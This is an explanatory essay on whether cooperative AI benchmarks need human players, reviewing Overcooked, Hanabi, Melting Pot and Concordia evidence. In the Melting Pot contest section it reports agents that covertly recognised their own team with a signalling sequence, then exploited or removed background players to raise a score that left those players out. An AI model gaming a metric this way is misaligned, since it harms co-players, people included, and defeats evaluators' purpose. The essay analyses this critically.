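# Should cooperative AI benchmarks require testing with human players?

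## What the question is and the terms it needs

A cooperative AI benchmark is a standard test of how well an artificial agent works with its co-players, who may be people or machines. Most benchmarks use agent-only evaluation, in which every co-player is another artificial agent. This makes the test cheap to run and easy to repeat. In a live human evaluation, people play with the agent in real time. Researchers disagree about whether a cooperation benchmark should have to include people, and the answer depends a good deal on what its scores are supposed to show.

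### Passing in a corridor

Suppose two agents walk towards each other down a corridor. Each can step to its own left or its own right. They pass if both step left or both step right, but if one steps left and the other right, they end up on the same side and collide. Each earns 1 point for a pass and nothing for a collision. After practice together, both agents always step left and never collide. Then a person replaces one of them. The person steps right, out of habit, and collides with the agent every time.

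The points are the reward, the number that training pushes an agent to increase. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. Here the rule is "step left". Stepping right would have earned the agents just as many points, so stepping left is also a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate that is useful only if the partners share it.

These agents learned by self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, but it fails in the corridor example. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why a person's mistakes help the agent when the two are opponents but hurt both when they are partners. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and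 expects 3 points, but gets 7 when its human opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the person to join it in choosing the best option, worth 8 points to each, but they get 1 each when the person chooses something else.

Cross-play means testing an agent with agents trained separately from it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give an example close to the corridor. Each self-play training run settles at random on teaching robots to swerve left or right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. If a share p of training runs settles on left, two agents from different runs pass each other with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is one half when the runs split evenly. The probability rises to 1 if every run settles on left, perhaps because of a quirk in the training code, but the person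 who steps right still collides with the agent every time.

Zero-shot coordination is working with a partner never met in training, without practising together first. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Strangers can't do this because nothing distinguishes the nine from each other. If both aim for a 1-point lever, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. They do better with the 0.9-point lever because it is the only one they can both single out.

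People would often solve such a problem differently. Treutlein and colleagues mention the old puzzle of where to meet a friend you have lost in New York, which people solve with knowledge of the city, and the custom of driving on one side of the road. The lever game excludes such clues by design, so an agent could play it very well without having learned any of the habits people rely on.

### Shared rewards, divided rewards and two test games

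The corridor and the levers are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two players meet at a doorway wide enough for one. Whoever goes first gets 3 points and whoever waits gets 1, but if both push forward or both hang back, neither gets anything. Both do better if one goes and the other waits, but each would rather go first. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games from DeepMind, includes many mixed-motive games.

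Much of the evidence on human players comes from two common-payoff games, Overcooked and Hanabi. Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen, and Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version to test coordination with people. In it, two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving point, which earns every player 20 points. They try to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. If both cooks try to enter the same square at once, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024).

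In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination. The game has five standard kitchens, and what a score means depends on the kitchen. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, either cook can do the whole job, though passing onions across the central counter saves a long walk.

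Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who hold their cards facing outwards, so that each sees every hand but their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. On each turn a player does one of the following:

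- gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and uses up one of the team's eight information tokens;
- discards a card, which recovers a token;
- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit.

Each card in a stack scores a point, so the maximum is 25. A team that loses all three lives scores 0 under the published rules, although many researchers let it keep its points. Players have too few hint tokens to describe every card, so good teams read more into a hint than its literal content. If a player points out a single red card early on, a sensible partner will guess that the card is safe to play. This makes Hanabi a severe test of whether partners share conventions.

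### Four claims that a score might support

A benchmark score comes from play with particular co-players and may not hold with others. These results can support four claims, which need different tests.

| Claim about the agent | Co-players the test needs | What the test has to record |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates with copies of itself | Copies of the agent | The team's reward |
| It cooperates with unfamiliar agents | Separately trained agents of a stated kind | The team's reward with each of them |
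| It cooperates with people | People, or a substitute known to predict results with people | The team's reward, and preferably who contributed to it |
| It cooperates in a way that leaves people no worse off | As for the claim about people | Each person's own outcome, against what they would have had otherwise |

One Hanabi agent's scores varied widely with its partner. Hu and colleagues tested a leading self-play agent that averaged 23.99 points with itself. In cross-play, where its partners were agents that differed from it only in their random seed (the number that determines the chance events in training), it averaged 20.99. With 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts and played one game each, it averaged 9.15, and 85% of the games ended with all three lives lost. Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points when this happened; under the published rules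 the average would have been much lower. Twenty games is a small sample, but the drop from the cross-play average is about ten times the standard error of the human result.

Tests with artificial partners and tests with people can also produce the same winner. Zhang and colleagues tested a set of Overcooked agents in three ways: in cross-play, with a human proxy (an artificial player built to behave like a person), and with 73 people. Their own new agent did best in all three tests, although people played in only two of the kitchens.

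A claim that a model cooperates well with copies of itself is modest, but sometimes it is enough. *DuoCook* (2026) is a cooking benchmark in which one model controls both cooks, and its documentation says that it does not test inference about an independent partner. A firm whose warehouse contains only identical robots might want just this kind of test. If the robots come from several makers, the firm needs to know how well they work with unfamiliar agents. Hu and colleagues consider a similar case, in which self-driving cars from different companies meet in traffic.

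"Unfamiliar agents" is a loose description, because in the strict version of zero-shot coordination the partners have also trained for zero-shot coordination, usually by the same method. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from ad hoc teamplay, in which the partner may have had any kind of training. The distinction matters in practice because experienced human players often use specialised conventions. Agents built for zero-shot coordination avoid these conventions and, according to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), fail to coordinate with partners who use them.

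Papers differ on how far a test with unfamiliar agents can support a claim about people. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work together, hypothesizes that cooperation with people and cooperation between agents rely on the same abilities. If so, agent-only scores should predict results with people fairly well. Hu and colleagues argue more narrowly that cross-play is a "cheap proxy" for potential with people, because an agent that cannot coordinate with others of its own type is unlikely to coordinate with a person. By that reasoning, a low cross-play score counts against an agent's potential with people, but a high score doesn't establish it. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, describe cross-play as the field's standard measure. They have designed, but not yet run, a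 study with human participants to test how well it predicts results with people.

The claim that people end up no worse off needs a point of comparison, such as what a person would have achieved alone or with a human partner. This claim doesn't follow from the claim about people, even in a common-payoff game, where the person's reward is the team's reward, because that reward may omit things people care about. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses a version of Overcooked with tomatoes and onions, and describes a hypothetical person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied set of artificial partners ignored this preference and added onions, which ruined the person's soup and made it worthless to the team, so the team's score fell too. If the person gave up on tomatoes and made onion soup, the score would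 recover, but the person still wouldn't get what they wanted.

Whether a test needs human players depends on the claim it is meant to support. Human players would add nothing to a test of how identical warehouse robots work together. A claim about people requires either testing with people or good evidence that a substitute predicts how people would perform.

### Three ways in which cooperation can exclude people

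Agents can cooperate well by their own measure and still exclude people. The most familiar problem, as with the person in the corridor, is that people cannot follow the agents' convention. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card is playable, a convention no human partner would understand straight away.

Some conventions are hard for people to use even after an explanation. Bard and colleagues describe HatBot, a hand-written Hanabi program that assigns a number to the move it recommends for each co-player, adds the numbers up and uses the remainder after division to choose its hint. Each co-player sees all the other hands, works out the other numbers and subtracts them to find their own. Bard and colleagues think people could learn this, but they consider the bookkeeping impractical for people in a related program,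 WTFWThat, which uses a code for the cards themselves. In five-player games, WTFWThat averaged 24.89 points out of 25, the best result of any program they compared.

In other cases people follow the convention but receive little of the gain. Suppose the agent in the doorway example never gives way. After a few jams, the person learns to wait. From then on the pair earns 4 points every time, the most the game allows, but the person gets only 1 of them. If a side door would have given the person 2 points, they would have done better to avoid the agent. A benchmark that reports only the total would still rate this as perfect cooperation. Scores in Overcooked and Hanabi cannot reveal the problem, because both games give every player the same score.

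An agent can also do the work without cooperating with its human partner. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in Overcooked by counting the times one player's action made the other's next action possible. An onion that one cook leaves on the counter counts if the other cook picks it up and it ends up in a served soup. Thirty-six students, five of them in a pilot, played with four types of agent built for zero-shot coordination. The number of these exchanges had a correlation of 0.81 with team reward in the Forced Coordination layout, where the cooks depend on each other, but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the openings people gave them, depending on the type of agent, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination.

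Ignoring an onion on the counter can be sensible, since it may be quicker to fetch another. But a person whose onions stay on the counter is contributing little, and the number of soups served does not show this. The score can also hide an agent's lack of contribution. Biswas and colleagues point out that people may make up for an idle agent, which then gets credit for their work.

### The main answers

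There are four main answers to the question of whether benchmarks should require human players.

- Always require people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson come close to this with their call for "centaur evaluations", in which, as *UpBench* (2025) summarises it, people and AI systems solve tasks jointly.
- Require people only for claims about people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, draw a similar line by stage of development, and reserve tests with real participants mainly for systems that are close to deployment.
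- Accept human proxies in place of people, once someone has validated them, as Dizdarević and colleagues propose for Hanabi with proxies that learned from more than 100,000 recorded games.
- Leave the choice of co-players to the researchers who run the test.

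## How a benchmark without human players scores cooperation

Melting Pot is the best-known test of how well agents cooperate with agents they have never met. It has no human players, although its designers had people in mind. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) explain the aim with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or most of the traffic. The cars have to cope in both cases, and also get along if every car on the road drives the way they do.

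### How Melting Pot works

Each test in Melting Pot is called a scenario and has two parts. The substrate is the game world, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of bots that the agents under test, known as the focal population, have not played with before. Researchers can train the focal population in the substrate for as long as they like and by almost any method, but they may not train it with those bots.

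Clean Up, one of the substrates, is a typical mixed-motive game. Players earn points by eating apples, which stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each player would rather leave it to someone else.

Scenarios come in three modes, which differ in who fills the seats:

- In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players. This tests whether the focal players' cooperation survives a few strangers, such as visitors to Clean Up who eat apples and never clean.
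- In visitor mode, background players outnumber focal players. This often tests whether newcomers can pick up local customs. In a berry-growing game called Allelopathic Harvest, four focal players who prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when most of them are the same colour, so the newcomers have to go along with green.
- In universalization mode, there are no background players, and every seat holds a copy of the same focal policy. A Clean Up agent that only ever eats would do badly here, because nobody would clean the river.

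Universalization is a form of self-play, and Leibo and colleagues included it to diagnose failures. One of their algorithms did well in training on a game about chemical reactions but scored poorly in this mode. Some of its agents had learned jobs that only worked if other agents did different ones.

The main advantage of this design is that new tests are easier to build. A new test for a single agent usually requires a new game, which takes a lot of engineering. In a multi-agent game, new co-players change the task even if the world stays the same. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates, or game worlds, and over 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. Researchers still use the substrates. For example, *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three of them to test whether a single policy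 can play several recognisably different characters.

The bots also take little work to make. A designer decides how a bot should behave, then trains it by rewarding that behaviour. For more complicated behaviour, the designer trains several simple skills and links them with a short program. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only if others are cleaning. The designer then runs each bot through 10 to 30 games with other bots and rejects it if it doesn't do what it was trained to do. The procedure doesn't include a comparison with how people play.

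### Whose points count

Melting Pot's official score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average number of points per focal player:

R̄ = (1/m) × Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

The sum runs over all players. E[Rᵢ] is player i's expected total reward, and m is the number of focal players. The term cᵢ equals 1 if player i is focal and 0 if it is a background player, so background players' rewards don't count toward the score.

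Suppose a resident-mode scenario has five focal players and three background players, and a benchmark tests two agents in the focal seats.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Points per focal player (the official score) | 18 | 20 |
| Points per background player | 14 | 5 |
| Average over all eight players | 16.5 | 14.4 |

Agent B wins on the official score because its five focal players together earn 10 more points than agent A's, but the three background players earn 27 fewer. Agent A would win if the benchmark ranked agents by the average score of all eight players.

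Agapiou and colleagues explain that they left the background players out of the score because they wanted one clear measure for the whole suite. Some of its games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is always another's loss and the total over all players is zero whatever the agents do. This is a good reason not to use the total in every game, but it doesn't apply to mixed-motive games like Clean Up, where the total depends heavily on how well the players cooperate.

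An agent can also earn a high focal return by staying out of the way. In one cooking scenario, Agapiou and colleagues found that an agent choosing its moves at random scored higher than any trained agent, because the bots were competent cooks and the trained agents got in their way.

### What the background players' results can show

The benchmark's designers, Agapiou and colleagues, say that it will always be desirable to measure the social consequences of AI in the real world, and they don't claim that simulation can replace studies of real people. They are concerned that researchers who work on AI's basic capabilities tend to test systems in isolation and consult those who study its social effects only after they have built something. A simulated society would let capabilities researchers look at social consequences while a system is still in development, much as some economists study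 an economy by simulating the people in it.

Both versions of Melting Pot propose secondary metrics. One is the background per-capita return, the average number of points per background player. Another measures how equally the background players share their points. Both papers suggest that the agents' effects on background players may indicate how they would affect people.

The equality measure is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and it ignores negative returns. If Agent B's three background players earned 5 points each, the measure would be 1, its highest value. If one earned 15 and the others nothing, it would fall to one third. It would also be 1 if Agent A's background players earned 14 each, so it needs to be read together with the average return.

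Leibo and colleagues tested both metrics on three training algorithms, each in a selfish version that pursued its own reward and a prosocial version that pursued the group's average reward. The background players generally earned more with the prosocial agents, usually without their rewards becoming less equal. But the prosocial agents did worse overall than the selfish ones on the official score.

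Melting Pot's scoring explains only part of this. Prosocial agents had learned to cooperate with one another, and uncooperative bots could easily exploit them. Sharing rewards also makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped. In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than chance. The two sets of results also cover different scenarios, because Leibo and colleagues calculated the secondary metrics only where background players were in the majority. That rule would have excluded the example above, which has five focal and three background players.

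When the background population includes no people, these metrics can still show that an agent gains at the expense of its co-players, and that one agent treats the same bots worse than another does. Such results are a useful warning, because an agent that takes points from every kind of bot may well do the same to people.

A good result for the bots is weaker evidence that people would do well. The designers trained many of the bots to behave in a particular way, whether or not it earned them points. A bot that cleans the river whatever happens will earn little with most partners, so its return depends heavily on its fixed behavior. Bots can react during a game, but they don't get bored, resent unfair treatment or refuse to play again. A researcher would also need to run the game with other background players in the focal seats to find out whether the agent makes the bots worse off.

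### What won the 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest in 2023 in which teams competed for the highest focal return. It attracted over 600 participants, with 23 teams in the final round. The teams entered agents for four mixed-motive substrates, and the organisers tested them in 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 games per scenario. Eight teams beat the best existing algorithm.

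The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which they measured as the total return of all players. They chose scenarios in which an agent could do both but ranked the teams on focal return alone, so an agent could win without promoting anyone else's welfare.

Trivedi and colleagues found that when a team's focal agents earned high returns, the background players often earned low ones. In the game Territory: Rooms, players claim areas of a map and can remove one another from play. In one recorded game, two focal agents cooperated very well with each other, but they removed the only background agent before sharing the territory.

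The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game instead of a trained policy. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains how its agents recognised one another. At the start of Territory: Rooms, each agent performed a set sequence of turns and shots. If a neighbour didn't do the same, the agent treated it as a background player and tried to take its territory and get it within firing range. The agents would have treated a human player the same way, because a human wouldn't know the sequence.

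Other teams had similar ideas. One wrote that it wanted its agents to cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma game and to cooperate weakly with background players, or even defect against them. Another wrote that the ideal strategy was to cooperate inside the group and defect outside it, but it couldn't tell the two kinds of player apart and trained its agents simply to cooperate.

In Clean Up, some focal agents lined up at the start to identify each other. They used this knowledge to coordinate, first cleaning the river to get the background agents to clean it too, then switching to eating apples. According to the appendix, this isn't necessarily antisocial, since somebody has to clean. But it is a good way to raise the focal return whether or not the background agents benefit.

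The organisers had expected that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they hadn't allowed for hand-written agents. They concluded that several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than the single score did. They also regretted averaging over the four games, because the top two teams had done very well in some and badly in others.

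### What the high-scoring entries were good at

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later tried to separate cooperative skill from other reasons for a high score, using the results of 81,600 games played by 26 contest entries. The contest organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative skills it required. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels, including reciprocity, forgiveness and convention following. They dropped duplicates and any label that wasn't associated with lower scores, reasoning that a scenario should be harder if it requires an extra skill.

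Each entry's estimated ability profile has a number between 0 and 1 for each of the seven skills, plus a "base chance" for how well the entry does when a scenario doesn't call for a skill. The model predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each skill. The number is the entry's ability if the scenario requires that skill and the base chance if it doesn't. Because the numbers are multiplied, strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another.

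Suppose one entry has a base chance of 0.95 but an ability of only 0.5 in reciprocity. Its predicted score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario that requires none of the skills, and 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37, in one that requires only reciprocity. A second entry, with a base chance of 0.9 and an ability of 0.8 in reciprocity, has predicted scores of about 0.48 and 0.43 in the same scenarios. The second entry does better when reciprocity is required, but the first wins a contest with equal numbers of both scenarios, with an average of 0.53 to 0.45.

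Tešić and colleagues found a pattern like this in the real entries. The high scorers had higher base chances, so their advantage was greatest where the scenario didn't require the seven skills. They were also stronger in some of the skills, but several low scorers did better at convention following and reciprocity, and some did better at treating newcomers well. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or acting under time pressure.

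Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the leading teams specialised in scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage, and these results fit that explanation. But general competence would also raise the base chance, since an agent that finds its way around the map quickly will score more in every scenario. The base chance also reflects any skills that the model leaves out, some of which may be cooperative. Some of the skills were needed in only a few scenarios, and the model predicted some entries' scores too poorly for Tešić and colleagues to profile them. The evidence for specialisation is stronger for the winning team, because the team itself described how its agents singled out background players.

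### The Concordia contest for language models

Melting Pot's agents move around small maps and can't talk. In 2024, many of the same organisers ran a contest for agents that act through written language, using the simulation framework Concordia. A language model acts as game master. It describes the situation to each agent, the agent replies with the action it will attempt, and the game master determines the result.

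Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five kinds of story. Friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants play short games that test trust and nerve. As in Melting Pot, the agents appear as residents or visitors among unfamiliar co-players.

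Teams wrote the program around the model, which handles things like memory and planning, but did not train the model itself. Every entry ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. This kept costs down and prevented richer teams from winning with a better model, but we can't infer from the results what today's much larger models can do.

To prevent selfish agents from scoring high, Smith and colleagues tried to design Concordia's games so that an agent does well only if it finds outcomes that benefit others too. If the design works, an agent's own score is a fair measure of its cooperation. Some of the final scenarios were exceptions, with co-players who offered no real chance to cooperate, to test whether agents would protect themselves.

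The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams entered agents for the final evaluation in 14 new scenarios. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or following conventions were among the hardest, and each requirement lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so over-tuning to those scenarios may explain some of the weakness.

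The five best agents then played in a final tournament with one another and the rational agent. The agent that had ranked first came last, behind the rational agent, and the one that had ranked fourth won. Smith and colleagues rated the agents with the Elo system, which chess players use to predict who will win. In the first round, the two agents were only 24 points apart, which gave the higher-ranked one about a 53% chance of beating the other, so some change in the order was likely. But in the final, the former fourth-place agent was 128 points ahead of the former leader, equivalent to a 68% chance of winning.

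No people played in any of these games. The organisers based some of the co-players on their own ideas of how people behave, such as naive altruists and stubborn types. The ranking changed when one set of artificial co-players replaced another, so it would be risky to assume, without testing, that the ranking would hold with people.

### What agent-only testing does well

Tests without people can be very large. Tešić and colleagues analysed 81,600 games. If each had lasted two minutes and included one person, they would have required 2,720 hours of human play. With so many games, researchers can compare agents across dozens of situations and detect small differences between them.

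The tests are also easy to repeat. A bot follows the same policy in every study, while people improve with practice and differ from one group to the next. Melting Pot comes with standard evaluation scripts, so a team can test a new agent with the same co-players that others used years earlier. Concordia's results are also repeatable if researchers use the same language model.

Bots also let researchers create situations that rarely occur with people, and change one detail at a time. The prisoner's dilemma scenarios in the 2023 contest included bots that cooperated until a partner defected once and then defected for the rest of the game. Other bots did so only after a second defection. Few human players would follow either rule so strictly. A researcher can compare how an agent performs with each kind of bot to see whether it learns from a first warning.

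Finally, developers get results quickly. In the first phase of the 2023 contest, teams could submit agents twice a day, and each agent had 15 minutes to complete four games of a scenario. At this speed, developers can find and fix obvious failures before they ask anyone to play with the agent. For example, the first Melting Pot study showed without human players that none of its algorithms had learned to cook together. But quick feedback also makes it easier to tune an agent to the score. The team that won in 2023 watched how its hand-written rules performed and adjusted them to raise a score that left out the background players.

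## When agent-only scores fail to predict how agents do with people

An agent can earn a misleadingly high score even if nobody tunes it to the test. If the test partners learned in much the same way as its training partners, they may share the same conventions, so the agent scores well with them but worse with people.

Coordination Ring, one of the five standard Overcooked kitchens, is a loop around a central counter, where two cooks block each other if they walk in opposite directions. Suppose a quirk of one training method leads 90% of its agents to walk clockwise, while people go either way equally often. An agent that always walks clockwise will work well with 90% of the other agents but only half the people. A second agent follows its partner's direction but sometimes misjudges it, so it works well with 80% of partners of either kind. The first agent would rank above the second in an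 agent-only test but below it in a test with people.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) points out that cross-play scores in Overcooked could mislead in this way. Evidence on how often agent-only scores mislead in practice comes from Overcooked, Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy.

### Agents that trained with themselves

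In 2019, Carroll and colleagues compared Overcooked agents that had learned from human play with agents that hadn't. They made about 16 recordings of pairs of people playing in each of the five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to build a model of a human player by behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded human play, and then trained an agent to work with this model. They used the other half to build a separate human proxy for the test, so that the agent wouldn't be tested with the same model it had trained with.

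The agents that hadn't learned from human play had trained either by self-play or by population-based training, in which a group of agents train together and altered copies of the best regularly replace the worst. Both kinds did very well when paired with themselves. With the human proxy, they struggled to match a cloned human policy playing in the same position, while the agent that had trained with the human model did much better.

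The proxy's own mistakes explain only part of the drop. Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test proxy, and it scored far higher with that partner than the self-play agents did, so a good result was possible despite those mistakes.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant but smaller than with the proxy.

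Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap shrank because people adapt. In the Cramped Room kitchen, self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even if their partner was standing in the way. People worked this out and moved, which the proxy couldn't do. But people couldn't fix everything. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot, so an agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one.

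In this study, the self-play scores were badly misleading about how agents would do with people. The proxy scores ranked the best kind of agent first but overstated its lead, because the proxy couldn't adapt to a partner that wouldn't change how it played.

### Agents that trained with varied partners

Carroll and colleagues' results suggested that agents need human data to work well with people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to do without it by making the artificial training partners more varied. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

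- The researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play. They save each one at the start of training, when it has reached half its final reward, and at the end. The separate runs produce different conventions, and the saved versions have different levels of skill.
- They train a new agent with all these partners. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues first tested their agents with unfamiliar artificial partners and used the results to choose which agents people would play with. The partners were a human proxy, a varied set of new self-play agents, and untrained agents that played very badly. The Fictitious Co-Play agent did best with all three.

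The tests with self-play agents and untrained agents favoured Fictitious Co-Play, because those agents resembled its training partners. Its result with the human proxy is more impressive, because it used no human data and still did better than a rival that had trained with a cloned human model.

The results also held with people. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 participants online, and each played 20 one-minute rounds with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. After every two rounds, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to every alternative.

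All three agent-only tests also correctly showed that the method depended on training with half-trained and untrained partners, though the size of the benefit varied a good deal. Without those partners, the agent's average fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7 with the human proxy, from 11.2 to 6.9 with the self-play agents, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with the untrained agents. The agent also did significantly worse with people.

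People clearly preferred the agent that had trained with a cloned human model to an agent from a group that had trained together, even though teams with either agent delivered about the same number of soups.

### Scores and ratings in Hanabi

Two Hanabi studies by Ho Chit Siu and colleagues focus on the difference between a team's score and a person's opinion of the agent. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021) compared SmartBot, a hand-written program that uses common human conventions, with the learned agent Other-Play+Aux. Other-Play+Aux did very well with other agents, but people rated it poorly, and a higher team score did not bring a higher rating. People reacted especially strongly to moves that looked irrational. The study left open whether people could prefer any learned agent to a rule-based one.

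*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to more agents and more people. Its aim was to find which measurements taken without human players would predict how people rate an agent as a teammate.

They began by collecting publicly available Hanabi agents and having each play 125 two-player games with every other. Let V(i, j) be the average score when agents i and j play together. The games gave three kinds of score for agent i:

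- its self-play score, V(i, i);
- its same-method cross-play score, the average of V(i, j) when j comes from a separate run of the same training method;
- its other-method cross-play score, the average of V(i, j) when j comes from a different method, including hand-written rules.

Siu and colleagues also measured how the agents played. They calculated the variety of an agent's moves as entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is the share of its moves that are of type x. Entropy is zero if the agent always makes the same move and highest if it makes all 20 possible moves equally often. They also measured instantaneous coordination, which is how closely one player's move is connected to the partner's next move, and counted obvious mistakes, such as discarding a card that the agent knows it could play.

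They then chose eight agents for 241 people to play with. Each person played a set of four games with one agent and a second set of four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The first game in each set was practice. After each set, the person rated statements such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing", and six of these ratings added up to a teamwork rating. People earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had good reason to care how well the team did.

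Other-Play+Aux had the best other-method cross-play score, 16.4 out of 25. Hu and colleagues designed its training method to stop agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent conventions. Any-Play+Aux, which learned with deliberately varied partners, came second with 16.1. People nevertheless gave both agents low ratings. They rated Other-Play+Aux about the same as SmartBot, which had scored only 10.4 with unrelated agents.

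Three agents trained with Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest ratings. The simplest plays almost entirely on the facts of the game, without reading hidden meaning into its partner's moves. The others build on it in steps, with each version assuming that its partner plays like the version before. They scored between 12.5 and 14.8 with unrelated agents. People also preferred learned agents to rule-based ones, which answered the question left over from 2021.

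People scored lower with Other-Play+Aux and Any-Play+Aux than with the Off-Belief agents, and also liked them less. A benchmark that ranked agents by their play with unrelated agents would have put these two agents first.

There are at least two possible reasons. The first, which Siu and colleagues point out, is that both agents were relatively likely to play a card they knew would not fit. Participants could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable, and 43% of the presses after the agent played a card followed a mistake of this kind. But the agents made this mistake at similar rates, in about 1.2% of moves for Other-Play+Aux and Any-Play+Aux and 0.8% to 1.0% for the Off-Belief agents.

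The choice of test partners may matter more. Several of the learned agents in the pool were closely related, and one group of agents used the same method as another with different network designs. An agent that shared conventions with these agents would score well without being any easier for a person to work with. Siu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they say that the score depends heavily on which agents are in the pool, and that a different pool could have produced a stronger or weaker link with human ratings.

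### What the correlations show

Siu and colleagues' abstract appears to contradict these findings. In it, they list an agent's ability to team with other AI among the measures that predict people's preferences better than the score people achieve with the agent. But in the body of the paper, they warn against assuming that people will prefer agents with higher cross-play scores. The correlations with teamwork ratings explain how both can be true.

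| Measure | Correlation, all eight agents | Correlation without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Same-method cross-play score | Not available | 0.23 |
| Other-method cross-play score | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

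RandomBot chooses legal moves at random. It does badly with every partner, and people dislike it, so including it makes almost any score look like a good predictor. With RandomBot in the data, self-play and other-method cross-play scores both correlate more strongly with ratings than the score with people does. Without it, the correlation for other-method cross-play almost disappears, and self-play correlates less strongly than the score with people.

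Only same-method cross-play remains slightly ahead, at 0.23 against 0.20. The abstract's claim is therefore true of same-method cross-play, but it is true of the other kinds only if the comparison includes an agent that plays at random. The warning in the text is about play with agents from other methods.

Even the remaining lead is doubtful, because the two correlations cover different sets of agents. Rule-based agents have no same-method cross-play score, so that correlation covers only the five learned agents, while the 0.20 for the score with people also covers two rule-based ones. The lead is also tiny. If we square the correlations to get the share of the variation in ratings that each measure accounts for, same-method cross-play accounts for about 5% and the score with people for 4%.

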